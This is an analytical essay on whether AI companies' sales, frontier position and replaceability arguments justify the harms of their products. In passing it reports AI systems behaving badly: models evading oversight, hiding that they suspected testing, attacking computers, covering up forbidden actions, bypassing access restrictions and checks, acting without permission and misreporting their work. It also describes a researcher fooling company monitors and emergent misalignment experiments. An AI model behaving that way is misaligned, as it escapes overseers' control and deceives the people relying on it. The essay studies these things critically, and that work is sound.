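A successful product brings in money from customers and also from investors, who see the sales, expect them to grow, and pay more for a share of the company. An AI company spends much of this money on compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run its models. It has to divide that compute among customers, capability research and safety research.

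Anthropic's last private funding round shows how strongly sales affect what investors will pay. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), the company said its revenue had reached a rate of $47 billion a year in May 2026, and that the new money would support safety research, more compute and product growth. The round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or 20.5 times that revenue, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At the same ratio, another $1 billion of annual sales would add $20.5 billion to the company's value, and Anthropic could raise about $1 billion more by selling new shares worth 5% of that increase. Investors don't apply a fixed ratio, though, because they are paying for future growth. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, quotes an investment firm's estimate that a $2 trillion valuation would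 require 50% growth.

Revenue can therefore matter even when investors pay most of the bills. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts reported by the writer Ed Zitron and summarized in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revenue covered about 38% of the costs, and investors covered most of the rest.

Anthropic relies less on investors to cover its running costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the results that the company added to its prospectus in November:

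| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was about $33 billion. The company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the cost of this short-notice compute at $5 billion.

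Customers have paid for most of what Anthropic has done so far. At the end of June, it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, about $10 billion less than the total it had raised. Mowshowitz concludes that it has spent very little, but that is true only of its investors' money.

But by the November filing, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Fried notes that Anthropic must make minimum payments however little of the capacity it uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and can leave. The public offering and private placement in November helped cover these commitments by raising more than $107 billion, over three times what customers had paid in nine months. Nearly all the money from the offering went to the company, because existing shareholders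 were selling fewer than 24 million of the 825 million shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

In principle, the funding argument justifies sales only until a company has paid for its safety research. But a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers needs the revenue even if its safety research is already funded.

### How much goes to safety

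None of those headline figures is specific to safety. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload" (quoted in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The research group Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, so safety spending is spread across those categories.

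The 6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, days after Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose to track compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* notes that the estimate covers one week, July 13 to 20, and Gan adds that it relies on best-effort labels.

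The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all compute is smaller. Gan calculates from the prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38% in 2025. At least 73% therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that 73% were research, safety's share of the total would be

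0.06 × 0.73 ≈ 0.044,

or a little over 4%. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter, so safety compute would have cost about $240 million, or 2% of that quarter's revenue.

This rough estimate applies data from one week in July to the three months before it, and it leaves out researchers' pay, which could add a lot. It may also be too high, because free users take some of the 73%. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. If the share was similar in the second quarter, those customers brought in at least $580 million, more than twice the estimated cost of safety compute. Some outside experts think much of that use was distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times to train another, so the figure doesn't measure income from injuring people.

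The estimate also depends on what counts as safety research. Safety and capability research overlap, and a company that wants to look careful has a reason to label the overlapping work as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company relabel capability research as something else.

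OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to assess. Epoch AI's estimates, which Gan collects, put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but they don't separate safety work from the rest. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, includes DeepMind's costs in its own accounts. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Nobody can fairly compare Anthropic's 6% with a rival's figure without common definitions.

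Even so, 6% is low by one prominent standard. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in 2024 for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

### What 1% of revenue would buy

A small share of a large company's revenue can still be a lot of money. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, and 1% of that is $680 million. Estimates from 2023 and 2024 put philanthropic funding for technical AI safety research at roughly $100 million a year. Funding has probably grown since, but even if all independent funding is now five times that amount, or $500 million, 1% of Anthropic's revenue would exceed it.

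There is good reason to take the funding argument seriously. A single successful company can outspend every independent funder of safety research with little effect on its shareholders. It can also give its researchers access to chips and models that a grant of the same size might not buy.

But the same arithmetic makes it harder to defend any particular harmful feature. Suppose that removing one would cost Anthropic 1% of its sales, or $680 million a year, and that the company cut its safety compute in proportion. If safety compute costs about 2% of revenue, the cut would be

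0.02 × $680,000,000 = $13,600,000

a year. Anthropic could make up this loss by moving a tiny fraction of its compute from capability research to safety. Lower sales would also reduce what investors are willing to pay, so the real loss would be larger, but only a small part of investors' money goes to safety compute as well. To show that safety research needs the revenue from a harmful feature, a company would have to explain why it could not protect the safety budget and accept slightly slower progress elsewhere.

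It might answer that slower progress would cost it its place at the frontier, but that is the positioning argument.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

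The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had tripled by the end of the four years, it could have kept the promise by giving alignment less than 7% of the total. OpenAI also did not say whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike made a similar complaint in public when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other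 groups. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he evidently still thought a company selling frontier models was a good place to do safety research.

In the months before Leike resigned, ChatGPT was already one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, and investors were eager to put money into OpenAI. If lack of money had been the main obstacle to safety research, his team should have been well supplied. But success also brought users who needed chips, and it made a better next model more valuable. OpenAI had more money to spend on safety, but spending it there meant giving up more elsewhere.

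OpenAI has made broader pledges since. After US senators asked about the 20% in the summer of 2024, the company said it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This could cover much more than the original research problem, including filters and tests for products already on sale. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand the risks of AI. The Foundation did not say in the announcement how much each would get. Its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so this pledge also depends on the company's commercial success.

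### When customers and researchers need the same chips

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the conflict over chips directly. In Gan's model, one AI company divides a growing stock of compute among three uses:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

where *x* is the share for capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for customers. Any increase in *s* has to come from *x* or *i*. Gan asks which of the two should give up compute, and when.

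The model covers the period from when AI can automate programming to when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. During this period, people could permanently lose control of AI. The risk adds up with each month the company spends at a given level of capability and with each step to a higher level. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk, so research done early protects more of the period.

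Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a total, *H*, and converts it into a probability of catastrophe:

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

At full speed, *P* is 75%. A regulator then tries to minimize *P* under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, and no capability advance may come more than 12 months late.

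Taking the extra safety compute from customers alone, with capability research fixed at 50%, lowers the risk substantially:

| Plan | Safety's share | Customers' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Steady increase | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Early increase, in two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Early increase, in twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | Rises as safety's share falls | 51% |

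The fall from 75% to 51% means that *H* drops by nearly half, from about 1.39 to 0.71. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the same kind of plan cuts *H* by the same proportion, and the chance falls to 14%. So well-timed safety work removes about half of the danger, whatever the starting figure.

The alternative is to take the compute from capability research. That slows progress and gives safety research more time, but it also delays the better models that customers want. Gan finds that the compute should come from serving customers if they would benefit greatly from the company reaching the end of the period sooner. But once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, each point taken from it delays progress so little that it becomes the better source. Anthropic's share of compute not used to serve paying customers is at least 73%, which is above that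 threshold. Gan concludes that the company should take compute for extra safety work from capability research, but acknowledges that its true research share could be lower because the 73% includes free users and internal use.

Anthropic also says in its prospectus that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that it sells less than customers would buy because it values compute for research more than the revenue that compute could earn. If so, Anthropic already gives up income, but largely for capability research.

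*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) shows that AI companies don't have to choose between selling products and slowing down. In its illustrative example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%, while raising the share for customers from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. The company could then sell much more and do much more safety research, while building stronger models more slowly. On the funding argument alone, this looks better than Anthropic's current division of compute, and only the need to stay at the frontier counts against it.

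Gan's numbers depend on judgments and assumptions, and should not be read as forecasts. The 75% is a judgment from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the effectiveness of safety research to match another of the group's judgments, which Gan interprets as meaning that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. The main version also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. If the danger continues at full strength past that point, a steady increase in safety compute still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Gan represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay and doesn't model how they would respond.

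In Gan's model, the company has the same total compute whatever its customers get, and its services have a value but no price. This is reasonable over a year or two, because Anthropic buys most of its compute well in advance. Over a longer period, a company that served its customers badly would earn less and could afford fewer chips. The model can therefore be used to test how well a company uses the compute it already has, but not the funding argument's claim that sales provide that compute.

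### Donations from AI wealth

Safety research can also get money from people who grow rich as an AI company's value rises. Some founders, staff and early investors give their gains to charities that work on AI safety. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round, has supported AI safety groups for many years.

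These sums could be larger than what the companies spend directly on safety. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, 80% of a 1% stake is $8 billion, which is 80 times the rough estimate of yearly philanthropic funding in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic also matches some of its employees' donations. Nolan reports that charges for this program came to $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about eight times the estimated cost of the company's safety compute in the previous quarter. However, the charges were non-cash, and donors can choose other causes, such as global health or animal welfare.

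This route strengthens the funding argument in one way. A company can direct its own researchers toward problems that suit its products, but independent groups can choose different problems, test the company's models and criticize it in public.

The objection is that such donors may favor groups that do not oppose the company. Staff who believe in Anthropic's strategy will see more value in research that helps it work than in campaigns to halt frontier development. Many also hold shares that would lose value if those campaigns succeeded. These beliefs and interests can affect which groups grow even if nobody gives an order or acts in bad faith. If safety groups came to depend on money from one company's staff, they might also hesitate to recommend limits on that company. Medicine has a similar problem when drug companies pay for research on their own drugs, even if the researchers are honest.

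This objection is plausible, but how serious it is depends on how concentrated the funding becomes. Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree about many things, and some may support its critics. Governments and older foundations also pay for AI safety work, and their money could balance the donations from AI companies. A reasonable test is to compare how fast two kinds of groups grow over the next few years: those that call for binding limits on frontier development, and those whose research the companies can use. If the first kind grows more slowly, the donations will still have paid for safety research, but for research that largely leaves the companies' own plans unchallenged.

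## Does safety work need a company that sells frontier models?

Some safety research needs frontier models, but much of it does not require developers to sell them. The positioning argument is that a careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models, learn from releasing them, and influence rivals and governments. There is good evidence that researchers need access to frontier models. Learning from release is a better argument for small, closely monitored releases than for large ones. Influence is the hardest benefit to verify because governments were pushing all the leading companies toward similar safety practices.

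### Why researchers want large models

Anthropic accepts that safety research could in principle use small models. In *Core views*, Anthropic argues that in practice large models differ from small ones in kind, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable ways. It gives four more specific reasons to work on them:

1. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
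2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it.
3. Safety methods may work better or worse as models grow, so researchers need to measure the trend.
4. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need convincing evidence, which Anthropic expects to come only from large models.

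Anthropic adds that research alone is not enough, and that someone has to build an organization that can quickly put new safety methods into real systems.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to large models, but they don't settle who should own the models or whether anyone should sell them. The point about safety methods has also weakened since 2023, because models that once counted as large are now small. Anthropic first demonstrated Constitutional AI in 2022 on a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and researchers can now download models more than ten times that size. The points about new dangers and convincing evidence have held up better, since a danger that appears only in the most capable systems won't appear in last year's models.

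### What insiders can see

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They need the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers access to these, so outsiders can do this work only on models that developers publish in full.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic increasingly needs to examine its models' internal activity. Companies have mostly monitored for bad behavior by checking models' actions and written reasoning. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has therefore built tools that translate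 a model's internal activity into text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, one of these tools revealed that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors in production, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have built those monitors for Claude without the company's cooperation, and the loss of visible reasoning is clearest in the newest models. Both points strongly support Anthropic's claim about access. But some of the work deals with problems that frontier development created. Lindsey's team now spends much of its effort investigating incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. That research is valuable once such models exist, but it can't by itself justify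 building them.

### What outsiders can find

One of the best-known recent findings in AI safety came from outside the companies. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a smaller set of examples) to write insecure computer code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the examples contained nothing like this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

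In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 unfinished sentences, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, wrote "end the friendship". The insecure-code version described hunting the person down with a gun.

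The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. So size mattered, as Anthropic had predicted, and two academics showed this without owning a frontier company. They also found that stopping the training early usually avoided the misalignment, because the models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before it appeared.

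Working through a public interface also limits how outsiders can apply the remedy. With the open models, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies every few training steps and could see when the misalignment began. OpenAI's interface did not let them do this for GPT-4o, so they trained it more gently instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

This research did depend on products. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), another outside study, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and in two open Qwen models. If OpenAI had not given outsiders access to its models and no developer had published any, outsiders could not have done either study. The studies are therefore evidence against the claim that frontier safety research has to happen inside a frontier company, but not against the claim that someone has to build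 and release the models. A service for developers was enough, though, and the research did not require ChatGPT to have hundreds of millions of users.

### The access that outsiders get now

AI companies have also begun to let outsiders examine unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning they write out as they work, and received non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI.

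METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, the nearest human equivalent of a model's written reasoning. METR sells no models, but it tested a frontier company's defenses from the inside. Google and Meta also took part in the wider exercise, so a company does not have to be a safety-focused lab to open its models to evaluators.

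In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company protecting its commercial lead would redact the same things. Either way, the public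 has to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

Financial ties also complicate these evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. METR discloses that AI companies have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

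Governments have some access to frontier models, mostly by agreement with the companies. OpenAI works with government testing institutes in the United States and Britain. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a 30-day window in which national security agencies could examine the models most capable of cyberattacks before release. The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized the testing framework in August without publishing it. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources*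 (2026).

As long as outsiders need a company's permission to study its models, safety researchers gain an advantage from owning a frontier model, because nobody can shut them out or redact what they see. A legal right of access for qualified evaluators would remove much of this advantage but not all of it, since evaluators can examine a training method but can't easily try a different one on a company's largest model.

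### Learning from release

OpenAI argues that iterative deployment makes later models safer, as well as giving society time to adjust. It once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and in 2019 it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems, and *How we think about safety and alignment* concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because real use reveals threats that laboratory tests miss.

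This depends on each model resembling the next closely enough for the lessons to apply. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive, and that some future models could be too risky for general release. In that case, it might limit a model to trusted users, or keep the model private and release tools that the model had developed.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the account subtly favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This burden of proof matters most for harms that build up slowly or are hard to trace to a chatbot, because evidence of them comes late.

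A related objection is that users become test subjects. Patients in a drug trial know that they are in one, and an ethics board can stop it, but people who used ChatGPT in April 2025 did not know that OpenAI was about to learn from them how much flattery was too much. Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the product, such as the victims of a scam or a cyberattack.

OpenAI replies that no set of tests can anticipate everything, so the choice is between learning early, while models are weaker, and learning late. Its best evidence is in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company let a limited number of staff use a model built to work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions on its internet access, published results where it had no permission to, and found ways past an automated check. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these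 failures. The company suspended access, built new tests from them, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, and it is good evidence that real use reveals what tests miss. But OpenAI learned this from closely monitored use by a small group of employees, without a public release or paying customers. Internal use can also harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, but it exposes far fewer people than a public release.

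A larger release can teach a company more about rare harms. Suppose a fault injures one user in a million. The chance that it injures at least one of *N* users is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*.

A trial with 10,000 users would almost certainly miss the fault, because there is only about a 1% chance that it would injure any of them. With 3 million users, that chance is about 95%, and the fault would injure about three people on average, compared with about 900 among all of ChatGPT's users. The company could therefore learn most of what it can about such a fault long before everyone has the product, provided that it recognizes the injuries when they occur. Recognizing them is hard because some of any 3 million people will come to harm for unrelated reasons, and an injury such as emotional dependence may take months to develop.

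So the argument from learning supports releasing in stages, watching each stage closely and pausing before the next. It gives little support to a launch moved up to beat a rival. The argument that society needs time to adjust favors wide release, since people can't get used to something they have never encountered. But it also favors a slow pace, and competing companies can't choose their pace freely.

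### The race to the top

*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes how Anthropic's race to the top is supposed to work. A company at the frontier can hire the best alignment researchers and has credibility with lawmakers. If it adopts a safety practice and still does well commercially, rivals can no longer call the practice impractical, and they may copy it to keep customers and staff. A company far behind the frontier would have much less influence, because rivals could dismiss it as being cautious only because it has little to lose.

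#### Written safety policies

The most common example is the written policies in which companies say how they will handle dangerous models:

| Company | Policy | Date | Main content when first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Safety levels tied to a model's dangerous abilities, with a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Risk ratings from low to critical, with release only at medium or below after safeguards |
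| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Critical capability levels that call for stronger security and limits on deployment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Risk thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons |

The policies have the same basic structure. Each company names abilities that would be dangerous, tests its models for them and sets safeguards for each level of ability. Anthropic published its policy first and its main rivals followed, which is consistent with a race to the top.

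But all of these companies were also under pressure from governments. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs in the weeks around the Paris deadline. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also helped to develop the idea, so it was not purely Anthropic's. Dubach concludes that parallel development under similar regulatory pressure could explain why the policies are alike, and that this makes the race to the top hard to disprove.

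OpenAI also claims some of the credit, writing that its own framework had become a leading model and had helped to inspire the Seoul commitments. The two explanations are compatible, because governments could more easily ask for written policies once a few companies had shown what one looked like. Anthropic probably made these policies appear sooner and influenced their form. The dates are weaker evidence that companies such as Meta would have published nothing without Anthropic.

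Companies can also weaken their safety commitments to match a rival's. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later replaced its firmest pledge with a non-binding framework.

#### Outside evaluators

The spread of embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, is a newer and better test, because the companies moved within weeks of each other. In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring them into Anthropic. On September 12 Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. On September 18 Anthropic named Accenture. On September 22 OpenAI said it was talking to METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, but Constantin noted that OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access, so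 its position was now vaguer than Altman's promise. OpenAI had caught up by November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and set out rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication.

This looks more like one company responding to another than the slow spread of written policies does, but there are other explanations. OpenAI was under pressure after the break-in at Hugging Face, companies had pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators, and a congressional committee had questioned both firms. European law had also required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing since August 2025. Competition with Anthropic probably affected the timing and details of OpenAI's offer, but a company in OpenAI's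 position would have needed some form of outside checking anyway.

#### Independent ratings

Ratings are a rough measure of how far good practice has spread. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published grades from a panel of outside experts. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. OpenAI had risen from a C in the previous edition that summer. The other companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or slightly worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

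These grades predate embedded evaluators, and a campaigning group chose the criteria. The grades fit a limited race to the top, in which three leading companies stay close together and the rest lag behind. They also suggest that companies find it easier to copy a published document or a testing routine than to solve the problem it addresses. Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and thought in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. If an example of caution reaches three companies while the technology reaches dozens, it does less good than Anthropic hopes. If Anthropic's presence also makes rivals move faster, that would count against whatever influence it has.

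#### Laws and lobbying

The written policies also became a model for legislation, which is probably the best evidence of their influence. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories that develop the riskiest models to writing a similar framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Laws can bind companies that would never copy a competitor voluntarily, so this kind of influence may matter more than the race to the top.

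The companies have not always lobbied for such laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required safety plans and made developers liable for some severe harms. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European rules as having met California's.

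Anthropic supported SB 53, a milder bill, the year after a stricter one failed. That can look like moderation or like a company choosing rules it already followed. SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which had been publishing a safety policy for two years. The endorsement still mattered because lawmakers could point to a leading developer that did not expect the law to ruin it. But state legislators developed both bills with advocacy groups that sell no AI, so commercial success is not the only way to influence the law.

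Anthropic's later record on state laws is harder to interpret. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate then rejected by 99 votes to 1. But in 2026 the company pitched lawmakers a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law. The two positions are consistent if the federal rules are strong enough to replace the state laws they override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. A company can use its access to lawmakers to strengthen regulation or to limit it, sometimes in the same bill.

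A company that sells to governments can also refuse some uses of its models. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the Defense Department tried to renegotiate those terms, Anthropic declined, and the department labeled it a supply-chain risk. Courts have split over whether the label was lawful. A research institute with no customers could not have challenged the department in this way. But the dispute also shows how limited a supplier's influence can be, because the government could punish the company and look for another supplier.

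### Having, releasing and selling

A company can have a frontier model without releasing it, and can put one into real use without selling it to everyone. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI learned this without ever selling the model. Three months earlier, the US government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

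The benefits that the positioning argument relies on call for different things:

| Benefit | Having the model | Limited release | Wide sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders study how it works | Sufficient | Adds little | Adds little |
| Outsiders study it | Sufficient if the company lets them in | Lets more researchers take part | Adds little |
| The company learns how it fails | Reveals some failures | Reveals many more | Reveals rare and slow-building harms |
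| Society adjusts to it | Adds little | Helps a little | Helps most, if it is gradual |
| Rivals and lawmakers take notice | Helps some | Helps some | Probably helps most |

The research benefits have the best evidence, and they mostly require a company to have a frontier model and let some outsiders use it. Selling models widely contributes most to the company's influence and to society's adjustment to AI. The evidence for those benefits is weaker, and neither requires a company to sell a product before testing it properly. A company may well be unable to afford to build frontier models for long without selling them widely. In that case, sales pay for its position as a frontier developer, and it has to show that this position is worth the harm its products do to people.

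## If a careful company held back, would others do the same harm?

A company whose products hurt people can argue that withdrawing the products would prevent little harm, because its customers would go to a rival. Quantitative evidence sometimes supports this argument. The argument is harder to defend when applied to the speed of AI development, and it doesn't settle whether the company wrongs the people its products hurt.

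### What "coming regardless" has to mean

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) explains replaceability with the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned down the job, a slightly less efficient person would have taken it and saved nine, so her taking it saves one extra life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm: if a company's chatbot injures ten people, and rivals would have injured nine in the company's absence, its presence adds one injury.

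Anthropic's whole strategy relies on the same subtraction, because it assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless. Askell and colleagues defend having careful labs at the frontier only on that condition. If nobody else were going to build powerful AI, there would be no careless rival to improve on, and a careful lab would be adding a danger to the world.

But "coming regardless" can mean that someone will build powerful AI eventually, or that someone would build it just as soon without this company. The large sums that companies and governments now spend on AI are good evidence that it will arrive eventually, but they don't show that it would arrive just as soon without this company. A few extra years could matter a great deal to safety research.

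The career advice organization 80,000 Hours did much to popularize replaceability, the idea that a job has less impact if someone else would otherwise do it, and later warned against relying on it too casually. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that being confident a job has little impact for this reason takes a much more detailed analysis, like the one 80,000 Hours had done for doctors. AI companies have not published a similar analysis of their products.

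### How much harm would withdrawing prevent?

Let *h* be the number of serious injuries that a company's product causes each year per million customers, and *k* the same figure for a rival's product. Let *r* be the share of the company's customers who would move to the rival if the company withdrew. For every million customers, withdrawing avoids

*h* − *r* × *k*

injuries a year. Some made-up numbers show how much the answer can vary:

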